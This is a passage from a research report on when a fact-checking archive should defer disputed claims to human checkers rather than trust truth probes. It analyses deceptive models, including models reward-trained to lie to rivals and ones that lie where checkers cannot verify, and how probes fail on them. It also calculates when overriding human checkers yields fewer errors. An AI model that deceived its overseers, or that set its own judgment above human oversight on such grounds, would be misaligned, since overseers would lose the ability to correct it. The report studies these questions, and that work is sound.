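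If the archive includes the checker's mistakes in c, as it should, deferring costs 0.05 for time and 0.1 for errors, or 0.15 in all. Under the rule, the archive would then stop after a single answer, because the leading candidate's risk of 0.1 is below c. This is a poor decision if many disputed claims are still to come. Over the next hundred, the archive would expect ten errors. Continuing until one candidate is two answers ahead would take about 1.4 more checks, at a cost of about 0.22, and would cut the expected errors to about one. Chow derived his rule by assuming that the decision on one question doesn't affect the loss on any other, which is false when answers change the weights. An archive that expects many disputed claims should therefore check more of the early ones than the rule requires.

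Depeweg and colleagues proved that the disagreement term D equals the expected information that a correct label gives about which model is right. For the probes with outputs of 0.97 and 0.03, a label gives an expected 0.81 bits of the one bit needed to tell them apart. For the probes that both gave 0.5, a label gives no information about which is right, although that claim is just as risky. Shared doubt is therefore still a reason to defer a claim, but the answer can be expected to help with other claims only when the probes disagree.

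Simulations of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples to have labeled, have compared disagreement with total uncertainty. In one simulation, an agent moved around a square and went back to the start whenever it crossed one edge, so its movements were hard to predict near that edge. One program requested labels for the points with the highest disagreement and another for those with the highest total uncertainty. After 150 rounds, the first fitted new data better, scoring 1.18 against 0.57 on a scale where higher is better. The two programs did about equally well on a task where both measures rose in the same places. These simulations had at most two dimensions, far fewer than the thousands of activations that a truth probe reads.

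### Why labels must come from disputed claims

When two candidates give the same label to a claim, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number. Their ratio doesn't change, so labeling more such claims can't help the archive choose between them, though the labels do count as evidence against the possibility that neither tracks the truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* tested probes fitted without any disputed cases, a situation it calls perfect aliasing. In its game, the model should tell allies a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell rivals the opposite. The main test used Google's Gemma-2-9B after reward training had taught it to answer falsely in every rival round. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random rival round with a true bit of 1 above one with a true bit of 0, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes fitted only to ally rounds averaged 0.006 over three training runs,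 ranking the rival rounds almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted to both kinds of round scored 1.000.

A comparison in Llama-3.1-8B is closer to the archive's problem because it involves two ready-made probes that had passed the same check. The experiment varied the wording of a short instruction telling the model to deceive rivals. The researcher fitted one probe to ally rounds with one wording and the other to ally rounds with a different wording. Both probes classified every ally round in the validation set correctly, but on the same rival rounds, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Their rankings of the rival rounds were nearly opposite, so a few labelled rival rounds would probably have separated them.

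Part of the gain may come from extra data, since the probes fitted to both kinds of round had about 700 training examples and the ally-only probes had about 350. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so a probe could have been reading a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything the model had worked out. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe fitted to both kinds of round then did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is some evidence against simple copying. However, the models in that version did not reliably deceive rivals, so it doesn't fully replicate the main result.

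The paper acknowledges that the remedy also has a practical limit. Fitting on both kinds of round requires labelled examples of deception, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may have none. For the archive, the equivalent would be claims on which a checker can prove popular opinion wrong. Misconceptions that later evidence overturned are one possible source, but if a model was trained on recent text, that text probably includes the corrections, and a probe might then label the claims correctly by following the new popular opinion.

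### Rules that use disagreement without weights

An archive that does not trust its weights can use a strict rule that doesn't need them. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) keep every classifier that gets all the labelled examples right and answer a new question only if all the remaining classifiers agree. If one of the original classifiers is always correct, it is among those that remain, so every answer given is correct. They also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee can answer more questions, because answering a question on which two remaining classifiers disagree means contradicting one that might be correct. The strict rule is the weighted rule with no "none" weight and c set below every candidate's weight, whatever the weights are.

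The share of questions the strict rule answers, its coverage, depends on the number of classifiers. For a finite list, El-Yaniv and Wiener's guaranteed coverage is 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, where N is the number of classifiers, m the number of labelled examples and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With eight probes, 100 labelled claims and a δ of 5%, coverage is at least 91%. With the 2²⁰ possibilities implied by Roger's estimate of 20 bits, the formula guarantees no coverage until the archive has about 727,000 labels. For linear classifiers in general, they proved that in the worst case the rule answers no questions, however many labels there are. For example, if probes read 4,096 activations and there are at most 4,096 labelled statements, then for almost any new statement, one linear probe that fits all the labels will label it "true" and another will label it "false",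 so the strict rule would defer nearly everything. The rule is practical only for a short list of candidates, and the coverage guarantee holds only for questions drawn from the same population as the labels.

The questions that the strict rule declines are also the ones worth labelling, a link that El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (2012). An active learner can request a label exactly when the survivors disagree, since their agreement already settles every other question. If the strict rule's rejections fall quickly as labels accumulate, the learner needs few labels. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, extended the link to noisy problems, where no classifier is always right. Their method keeps every classifier whose error rate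 on the labelled sample is close to the lowest, and answers when all of those agree. With high probability, its answers match those of the best classifier in the class, which may itself be wrong. They proved that few rejections and few label requests go together, and that both depend on the disagreement coefficient. For the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a small share of questions, the coefficient is the share on which any of them differ, divided by that small share. For eight probes it can't exceed seven, because each of the other seven adds at most one small share. It can be much larger for a class with infinitely many slight variations.

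Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, applied disagreement-based requests to learning to defer, where the expert's answers are scarce. They assume that some pair of program and deferral rule makes no errors, and that true labels are already available for the program's side of the problem. Two pairs that still look error-free can then give different results only on questions that one defers and the other answers, so only those are worth sending to the expert. This works if there is a single error-free pair. But if the program and the expert are both right about some questions, a pair that defers them and a pair that answers them are equally good. No expert answer can rule either out, so the search can stall.

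The algorithm Disagreement on Disagreements keeps a set of functions that each predict where the expert is wrong, and asks the expert only about questions on which the remaining functions differ. It then uses the learned pattern of mistakes to fit the classifier and the deferral rule together. The number of expert answers needed grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error the user will accept, so halving ε adds a roughly fixed number of answers. With randomly chosen questions, the bound on this number grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε makes it about four times as large. In a small simulation, inputs above 0.3 had predictable labels that the expert got wrong, and inputs below 0.3 had random labels that the expert got right. The algorithm reached a given error with fewer expert answers than ordinary joint or separate training. The proof assumes that some function in the set predicts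 the expert's mistakes perfectly, which would be unusual for a human expert.

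## When the person deferred to shares the view of one candidate

The last section assumed that fact-checkers make mistakes at random, so their wrong answers favour neither candidate. That assumption fails in the case Burns worried about, where the two remaining candidates are the human-opinion feature and a feature for the model's own view, here called the belief feature. When the two features disagree, a fact-checker will probably side with the human-opinion feature, because the checker is one of the people whose opinions that feature tracks.

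The learning-to-defer rule hands a question to the expert when the expert is more likely than the program to be right. The analysis below, which is this report's own, applies that rule to claims on which these two features disagree.

### A checker who repeats the common view

Suppose the belief feature has a candidate weight of 0.7, the human-opinion feature has 0.3, and "none" has 0. Suppose also that the checker gives the popular answer with probability 0.95, whichever feature is right. The checker is right if popular opinion is right and they repeat it (0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285), or if it is wrong and they depart from it (0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035), for a total probability of 0.32. The belief feature is right with probability 0.7. Over a hundred disputed claims, the archive should expect 68 errors if it defers them all and 30 if it publishes the belief feature's labels.

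No other repetition rate would help. If the checker repeats popular opinion with probability r, the checker's accuracy is

r · w(opinion) + (1 − r) · w(belief)

The checker's accuracy is a weighted average of the two candidate weights, so it can't exceed the larger one. Swapping the weights, so that popular opinion has 0.7, raises the checker's accuracy to 0.68, but the archive would get 0.7 by publishing the human-opinion feature's label without asking anyone.

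The closest precedent is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. If the person allows the action with a fixed probability p, regardless of U, waiting is worth pU, which is never more than the larger of U and 0. If the person allows it only when U is positive, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether U is positive. The paper gives the example of a toddler riding alone in a driverless car, who should not have an off switch because the toddler's choice carries too little information.

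*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that when the person is only partly rational, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Likewise, an archive that put all its weight on the belief feature could only lose accuracy by deferring to a fallible checker.

### What a real check is worth

The result changes if the checker's answer depends on the truth, because the checker has time to look or has evidence that the program lacks. Suppose the checker still gives the popular answer 95% of the time when that answer is right, but only 20% of the time when it is wrong. The checker is then right with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.845. This is 0.145 higher than the accuracy of the belief feature, so a check is worthwhile if we count it as less than 0.145 of an error.

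In a hundred disputed claims, the checker corrects the belief feature 28.5 times on average and wrongly overrules it 14 times, a net gain of 14.5 correct answers. With these weights, deferring to a checker who gives the popular answer 95% of the time when it is right reduces errors only if the checker gives it less than about 41% of the time when it is wrong.

A checker can have useful information and still be the wrong person to decide, because deferring helps only if the checker's answer could change the archive's choice. If the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the same careful checker would be right 81.5% of the time, while choosing the belief feature would be right 90% of the time. Even if the checker gave the popular answer, the belief feature would still have a weight of about 0.65 by Bayes' rule, so the archive should keep its label.

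*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether a person adds information that a program lacks. The person adds nothing if, among cases with the same inputs to the program, their answers are unrelated to the truth. The test pairs nearly identical cases and randomly swaps or keeps the person's two answers in each pair, many times over. If the real answers contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the person is probably using information the program doesn't have. The paper applies the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, yet the test gave strong evidence that their decisions contained information missing from the score. The archive could run the same test on its checkers, but only with disputed claims whose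 answers it later learned.

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for such a test. Suppose the two features agree on 900 of the archive's thousand claims and are always right when they agree. A checker who gives the popular answer 95% of the time would be right on 855 of those and about 32 of the other hundred, or 89% overall. If the checker reports 89% confidence in every answer, that figure is right on average. But the program is only 70% sure on the hundred claims where the features disagree, so a rule that followed whoever was more confident would side with the checker on all of them. It would be right about 32 times instead of 70.

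*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their accuracy. It proves that any fixed rule combining only these probabilities will in some situation do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. The one exception is that a rule can safely follow a party who is completely certain, because a calibrated party is never wrong when certain. Otherwise, the archive needs the same doubly labelled claims as learning to defer.

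### Unchecked answers used as labels

The archive may also use the checker's answers to update its candidate weights. Suppose it assumes, as in the last section, that each answer is 90% reliable and that mistakes favour neither candidate. Each popular answer then multiplies the odds for the human-opinion feature by nine. Starting from 0.3, its weight rises to 0.79 after one such answer and 0.97 after two. But if the checker gives the popular answer 95% of the time regardless of the truth, there is a 90% chance that the first two answers will both be popular. In that case the archive should not change its weights, because the answers are equally likely whichever feature tracks the truth.

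The careful checker's answers should change the weights, but by an amount that depends on the answer. The checker is 4.75 times as likely to give the popular answer when popular opinion is right as when it is wrong (0.95 against 0.2). The checker is 16 times as likely to give the unpopular answer when popular opinion is wrong as when it is right (0.8 against 0.05). Treating the two answers as equally strong evidence in the archive overstates the support for popular opinion.

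Training on such answers causes a related problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied systems rewarded for matching an evaluator's best guess. They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern the system can learn, any system that performs optimally under all conditions will give the evaluator's answers, mistakes included, instead of reporting its own beliefs.

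Flawless labels reduce this risk but do not remove it. In the researchers' example, a program learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, which are all correct. If later code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, the program might report them or might give the answer the engineer would have given, since both policies fit the training data perfectly. The proof assumes a training method that does not favour one optimal system over another, so it shows that the bad outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

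More labels won't help if people never notice a certain kind of error. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) states a weaker condition than perfect human judgement. For every problem that can occur, some observations must lead people to believe it is present, but people need not understand everything they see. Where this condition fails, a checker gives the same answer with or without the error.

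The archive therefore needs to record how each checker reached an answer. An answer based on a court file or a laboratory result can count as a trusted label, but an answer from memory should not, at least on claims where the two features disagree.

### Other pairs of candidates

The value of a check depends on which two candidates disagree. Suppose one is the belief feature, with a weight of 0.6, and the other tracks what a deceptive AI system would say, with a weight of 0.4. A competent deceiver would lie mainly where nobody can check, so the two features would disagree mostly on claims where the checker can only guess. A guess is right half the time, which is worse than always following the belief feature (60%). If the lies are persuasive and the checker sides with the second feature 70% of the time, whichever feature is right, accuracy falls to 46%. The checker adds information only with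 evidence that the deceiver did not expect, such as an unannounced inspection, or after a later event has settled the claim.

Deferral helps more when a claim is vague. "The city has a million residents" may be true of the metropolitan area and false of the municipality, and a model might have a feature for each reading. Each feature would then be correct under its own reading, and the archive would need to find out which reading the person who submitted the claim meant. Suppose the features have equal weight. A checker who identifies the intended reading 90% of the time, and gets the fact right 80% of the time under whichever reading they choose, gives the right label 74% of the time, compared with 50% if the archive picked a feature itself. The archive would do better still to ask the checker only which reading was meant and then use the matching feature, which would be right 90% of the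 time. Friedl and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every question refers unambiguously to one fact.

### Burns's test on questions beyond people

Burns's method for telling the two features apart without labels uses questions too hard for any person, on which only the human-opinion feature should stay near 50%. This assumes that a model represents opinion separately from truth, and some evidence suggests that it can. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed was almost perpendicular to the truth probe. The paper cautions that its truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

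Suppose the archive has two candidates, P and Q, and each is equally likely to be the human-opinion feature, with the other being the belief feature. On questions people can't answer, the human-opinion feature stays near 50% in six cases out of ten, and the belief feature in two out of ten. If P is near 50% on one of these questions and Q is confident, that result is six times as likely if P is the human-opinion feature than if Q is (0.6 × 0.8 against 0.2 × 0.4). Two such results raise the probability that P is the human-opinion feature to 97%, without any labels.

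The test works only if people have no opinion on the questions, and people hold firm views on many things they can't know. If the human-opinion feature stayed near 50% on only one question in ten and the belief feature on three in ten, the same result would be nearly four times as likely if P were the belief feature. An archive that assumed the earlier rates would then identify the wrong feature and grow more confident with each question. A strong model may also represent what other well-informed agents would say, and those features could give probabilities as far from 50% as the belief feature does.

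Contrast-consistent search makes the test harder to run because it trains probes to avoid outputs near 0.5, which the test is meant to detect. Experiments suggest that probes are often confident where they shouldn't be. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political statements that express values and have no factual answer. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of about half would mean that a method was equally confident on both. The share was below 60% for every method that used no labels, or only labels from an easier task, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well. The experiments tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, on questions of value, so they are only indirect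 evidence about a stronger model on hard questions of fact.

Burns's test does not identify claims worth deferring, even where it works. If the human-opinion feature is near 50% because people have no view, a checker without new evidence is guessing. If it strongly favors one answer and the belief feature favors the other, the checker will probably repeat the popular answer. Evidence available to the checker would make a check worthwhile, but neither feature's output measures it.

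### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers cannot yet run Burns's test as he described it, because they would need the answers to questions that no person can settle. They can instead train a model to make known mistakes and see which answer a probe recovers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and wrongly when the name Bob did. They made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve datasets. Bob's mistakes followed rules. On addition problems, for example, he accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

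The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions, where the correct answer is also what the model will say. On Bob's questions, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts. When they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the figure was 75%. So the probes mostly tracked the truth rather than the model's output, although both fit the training data equally well.

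Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answers. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the difference after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% after training on all the questions, the way its designers intended it to be used.

Mallen and colleagues also built a warning signal that needed no examples of wrong behaviour. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on a new question departed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. A deferral system can use such a signal to find questions on which the model's answer is suspect, but the signal doesn't measure whether a person would do better.

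Later work has found the same pattern across layers, along with less reassuring results. In the game with allies and rivals in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the ally-only probes ranked rival rounds backwards at the last layer but correctly at some earlier ones. The result also varied with training settings. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained on the same task with different step and batch sizes, had final-layer scores of 0.056 and 0.815. The higher-scoring version had not learned to lie consistently and gave rivals the same answer whatever the truth was. The paper also cites a 2026 result in which the average out-of-domain score of probes on four models fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes.

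These experiments make Burns's hope more plausible for middle layers, but all of them involve artificial mistakes with a clear cue in the prompt, such as a name or a role. Popular misconceptions have no such cue, and the model learned them from the same text as everything else.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different errors. Suppose a probe and a checker are each right on 80% of claims. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they make the same errors and so always agree. Experiments with real raters are needed to measure how much human and machine errors overlap in practice.

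### Deferring for reasons other than accuracy

The main reply to this analysis is that there are reasons besides accuracy to leave a decision to a person. People may want someone they can hold to account, or may not want a system with unknown goals to have the last word. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its AI model should behave, takes a strong version of this view. It forbids the model to undermine appropriate human oversight, even to stop someone else's far more dangerous bioweapons attack. Anthropic accepts the worse outcomes in such cases in return for predictable behaviour. The rule concerns actions, not factual labels, but it involves the same choice to accept some worse outcomes so that people stay in control.

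In the terms of Chow's rule, this means that the cost of an error depends on who makes it. Let a checker's error cost 1 and a program's error cost M. The archive should then defer when the checker's chance of error is less than M times the program's. For a checker who gives the popular answer 95% of the time regardless of the truth, the required M is:

| Weight on the belief feature | Program's chance of error | Checker's chance of error | M needed to justify deferring |
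|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 94 |

The stronger the evidence against popular opinion, the more the archive must care about who makes the mistake.

Doubt about the weights does not have the same effect. If the belief feature should have a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.7, popular opinion has a weight of 0.6 and the checker would be right 59% of the time. The archive would still do slightly better by publishing the popular answer itself.

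The fact that some mistakes are more dangerous than others does not justify deferring either. Suppose the claim is that a town's water is safe to drink, and that wrongly publishing "safe" has a loss of 10 and wrongly publishing "unsafe" a loss of 1, whoever decides. If the belief feature gives "safe" and popular opinion "unsafe", the expected loss is 3 for publishing "safe", 0.7 for publishing "unsafe", and about 0.82 for deferring to the checker who repeats popular opinion. The archive should therefore publish "unsafe". If the belief feature gives "unsafe" and popular opinion "safe", the expected loss is 0.3 for publishing "unsafe" and about 6.7 for deferring, 22 times as much, because the checker will nearly always call the water safe.

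The archive can avoid that outcome by letting the checker veto a "safe" answer rather than make the whole decision. The archive then publishes "safe" only when the program and the checker both give that answer. Similarly, the person in the off-switch game can stop the robot's action but can't order a different one.

Weighting errors by who makes them therefore needs its own justification. One is that a checker's mistakes may be easier to correct. If a reader can challenge a checker's ruling and get it reversed the next day, while a program's mistake spreads to every copy of the database, the archive could estimate M from the difference in damage. It would also have to use the same M on claims that nobody disputes. At M = 2.3, it should defer a claim on which the program has a 5% chance of error and the checker 10%, and claims like that could use up all hundred daily checks.

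Another reason to defer is legitimacy, meaning that a person ought to decide whatever the error rate. Anthropic's questions for judging whether someone's use of power is legitimate cover fair process, accountability and transparency. Applying them to the archive would suggest a published rule for which claims go to people, a way to appeal against a checker's decision, and a note on the label when the program disagreed. The checker would also need the time and records to reach a different answer, since otherwise the human decision would only endorse the popular view. With the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, this arrangement would add about 38 errors per hundred disputed claims if the checkers only repeated popular opinion, and prevent about 14 if they could really check.

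## Benchmark experiments on disagreement signals and learned deferral

The error rates for the archive's probes and checkers in the last two sections were invented. Researchers can measure real ones with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark results give only limited support to using disagreement in place of a confidence score. In one study of unreliable labels, disagreement ranked cases better than a model's own confidence did, but models that differ only by random variation in training share many of their mistakes. Learned deferral has beaten confidence-based rules most clearly in tests where the expert was simulated.

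### How often two training runs disagree

Training the same neural network twice gives two models that answer some questions differently, because each run starts from random weights and sees the examples in a random order. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that two such models disagree on about as many new questions as each of them gets wrong. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions would therefore disagree on about 10%, although the rate could be anywhere from 0%, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if they share none.

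One experiment used ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. When the two networks in a pair had separate training photographs and different starting weights, they were wrong on 33.6% of new photographs and disagreed on 34.8%. When only the starting weights differed, the error rate was 33.7% and the disagreement rate was 30.7%. The disagreement rate also followed small changes in accuracy caused by altering the network's width, depth or training settings. An organisation with two such models could therefore estimate their error rate without any labels.

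Calibration explains why the rate at which two training runs disagree can match their error rate. A set of runs is calibrated if, at every level, the percentage of runs that label a claim "true" matches the percentage of such claims that are true. Suppose 80% of all possible runs would label each of 100 claims "true", and 80 of the claims are true. On average, a randomly chosen run mislabels 20% of the 80 true claims and 80% of the 20 false ones, which is 16 of each, or 32 errors in all. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on a claim with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 32%. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average whenever calibration holds, and that the gap between them can't exceed a measure of how far the runs are from calibration. In the experiments even single pairs came close to equality, which the proof does not explain.

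With two possible labels, two models that disagree as often as each one errs share half of their errors. Suppose each model mislabels 100 of the archive's thousand claims, and they disagree on 100. Exactly one of them is wrong on each disputed claim, so each makes 50 errors there, and both are wrong on the same 50 claims elsewhere. Deferring the disputed claims to a perfect checker removes 50 errors and leaves 50 among the 900 published labels, an error rate of 5.6%. That is half an error removed per check, about the same as for the first hundred deferrals in Chow's uniform example, where the program used only an accurate confidence score.

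The equality between the disagreement and error rates also depends on calibration for the questions at hand. Suppose 90% of runs label each of 100 popular beliefs "true", but only 30 are true. Two runs still disagree on 18% of them on average, but a single run mislabels an average of 3 true ones and 63 false ones, an error rate of 66%. The archive could detect this only with labels, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that needing labels to check calibration would defeat the purpose of the method. They also trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on another, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks that had already learned from a large photograph collection, the disagreement and error rates stayed close except in three combinations of training and test styles, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches.

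A deferral rule needs a risk estimate for each question, but the runs' disagreement rate equals their error rate only over whole sets of questions. The runs disagree more often than they err on many questions and err more often than they disagree on many others, and these differences happen to cancel out across the set.

### Answering only when the vote is clear

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, used disagreement between training runs to decide when to abstain. They worried that two equally accurate models might treat the same loan applicant or patient differently because they were trained with different random seeds. Their selective ensemble trains several models, counts the votes for the two most popular labels and calculates how likely a vote that lopsided would be if the two labels were equally popular. It answers only if that probability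 is 5% or less.

With five models the ensemble can never answer, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 6.25% when each vote is a coin toss. With ten models it needs at least nine votes for one label, and with twenty it needs fifteen. On any question, the rule guarantees at most a 5% chance of giving a label other than the one most training runs would give, but that label may still be wrong.

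The tests used seven datasets, mostly from finance and medicine, with 200 to 500 trained models for each. On 57% of the test cases in a small German credit dataset, at least two of 24 single models that differed only in their random seeds disagreed with each other. On the other tabular datasets the share was between 6% and 10%. Selective ensembles of ten or more models did not contradict each other on any test case.

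The published accuracy figures also show how many errors the abstentions caught. The calculation in the table assumes that an ordinary ensemble of ten models, which always answers, gives the same label as the selective ensemble whenever the selective ensemble answers.

| Dataset | Errors of the ordinary ensemble | Cases the selective ensemble declined | Share of the errors among the declined cases |
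|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin dosing | 31.2% | 5.0% | 7% |
| Taiwanese credit default | 17.8% | 3.9% | 10% |
| Adult (income) | 15.7% | 4.3% | 13% |
| Colon tissue images | 7.2% | 3.2% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 8.0% | 5.9% | 34% |
| Seizure detection | 2.5% | 2.6% | 44% |
| German credit | 25.4% | 29.1% | 48% |

The ordinary ensemble was wrong on 42% to 56% of the declined cases, so the rule did find cases where the ensemble's answer was about as good as a guess. But most of the errors were on cases it did not decline. For warfarin dosing, at least nine of the ten models gave the same label on about 93% of the cases the ensemble got wrong, and no rule based on their votes could single those cases out. Adding models makes the rule miss more errors, because a larger ensemble identifies the majority label more reliably and so declines less often. With twenty models, the warfarin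 ensemble declined 3.1% of cases and caught only about 4% of the errors.

Black and colleagues aimed to prevent inconsistent answers rather than find errors, and they distinguish this from abstaining on uncertain answers. They cite earlier work in which a model's confidence did not reliably show whether models from other training runs would give the same answer. They mainly compare their method with single models and ordinary ensembles, so their results do not show whether the votes rank errors better than a confidence threshold would.

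### Disagreement against one model's confidence

In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for models trained on labels that are sometimes wrong. The archive would have this problem if it trained its program on its checkers' past decisions. The method needs an estimate of how often labels are wrong, which it uses to pick a random set of labels that could plausibly be wrong. It reverses those labels, trains a new model on the resulting data, and repeats the process many times. The disagreement score for a case is the share of the new models that contradict the original model. A high score means the prediction depends on which labels happened to be wrong.

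The researchers applied this to 992 experiments that looked for enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate genes. A model with 13 inputs predicted which experiments would succeed, and the laboratory could skip the least certain ones. When it skipped 20%, choosing them by disagreement rather than by the model's own predicted probability improved the hit rate (the share of the remaining experiments that succeeded) by 10.7%.

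This is the most direct evidence here that disagreement can work better than confidence, but it comes from one small dataset and a simple model. The enhancer results include false positives, and the researchers took each experiment's p-value as the chance that its result was a false positive. They counted an experiment as a success if it was statistically significant, so the hit rate probably includes some false positives too. The models also differed because of uncertainty about the labels, which a single model's predicted probability may not reflect. Two runs that differed only in their starting weights would not have captured that uncertainty.

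In a second test, on a hospital dataset of 15,254 cases, Nagaraj and colleagues reversed 20% of the positive labels. Using a score they call ambiguity to abstain on 40% of the cases reduced the error rate on the rest by 6.6% compared with abstaining by predicted probability. In this test, the score compares each retrained model's prediction with a corrected version of the label already recorded for the case. It therefore needs an unreliable label for every test case, and some of the gain probably comes from this extra information. The method also had the correct noise rate, because the researchers had set it. An archive would have to guess the rate, and the researchers name this as the method's main limitation.

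Another way to use an ensemble is to average its networks' predictions. In Rabanser's thesis, this improved the ranking of image classifications more than temperature scaling did. The average combines the networks' shared uncertainty with their disagreement, so the result does not show how much disagreement adds.

Sampling several answers to the same question from one language model gives something like an ensemble. If the answers agree, the common answer is usually right. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether a probe adds information beyond this agreement. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through its layers four times. It solved logic puzzles that gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the activations over the first 48 tokens of the model's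 reasoning, before the model had stated an answer.

Kirin compared two ways of deciding which answers to accept. The first used the length and probability of each finished answer, features of the puzzle, and the number of other sampled answers that agreed. The second used all of these plus the probe's score. The area under the risk–coverage curve was practically the same for both, differing by 0.0004 on the puzzles and by the same amount in the other direction on school mathematics problems.

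The probe still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model's answers agreed. In 1,855 cases, an answer matched all the other usable answers to the same puzzle, and 36 of these answers were wrong. Among these 1,855 answers, the probe scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 77%. The model answered each puzzle four times, so the 36 errors may come from as few as nine puzzles.

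Suppose the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Deferring the 10% of these answers that look riskiest would then take about 190 checks and catch about 10 of the 36 errors, or one error per 19 checks. Under Chow's rule, this would be worthwhile only if making an error were more than about 20 times as bad as doing a check.

Some of Kirin's other comparisons favour probes more. A probe that read the reasoning up to the final-answer line improved on simpler features such as answer length and probability. When the model kept only the 70% of answers with the best scores, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% without the activations. This comparison did not include agreement, and the reasoning often already contained the conclusion. A separate language model that read the same 48 pieces of text as the early probe predicted correctness about as well, so much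 of the information was available in the text itself. All the positive results for the early probe come from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

### Models that learn to differ

In these experiments, the members of an ensemble learned from nearly the same data and probably relied on much the same clues. Burns's candidates would differ in a more important way, because one would track truth and another would track human opinion. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, came closer to that case by training models to rely on different clues. Their method, D-BAT, first trains one model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model to fit the same labelled examples while giving different answers from the first on a separate set of unlabelled examples. The penalty for agreement is

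A = −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to labels 0 and 1. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the models give different labels if each draws its label at random according to its own probabilities. The penalty is zero when both are certain and they disagree, and it grows without limit when they are certain and agree.

In a simple example, each digit in the labelled pictures always has the same colour, so a model can identify it by colour or by shape. A network usually learns colour, the easier clue. If the unlabelled pictures contain new combinations of colour and shape, a second model that must disagree with the first on them can't rely on colour in the same way, so it learns shape. The researchers proved this for a simplified case with two clues that each predict the label perfectly.

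They then tested the models on pictures where the easy clue no longer worked, or on pictures from a new source. The table gives one model's accuracy after ordinary training and after D-BAT with unlabelled pictures from the same source as the test pictures.

| Test | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digits joined to pictures of clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
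| Digits joined to pictures of vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Birds on land and water | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Household objects | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |

The gains were largest on artificial datasets in which the researchers had planted two clues, and small on the photographs of birds and household objects. When the unlabelled pictures came from a different source than the test pictures, accuracy fell to 88.8% on the tissue slides and to 58.0% on the vehicles.

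D-BAT produces candidate models but doesn't choose between them. The researchers kept whichever of the two models was more accurate on a validation set. That requires labels, which the archive lacks for uncheckable claims. The archive could still use D-BAT to build a shortlist of models, with checkable claims as the labelled examples and uncheckable ones as the unlabelled set.

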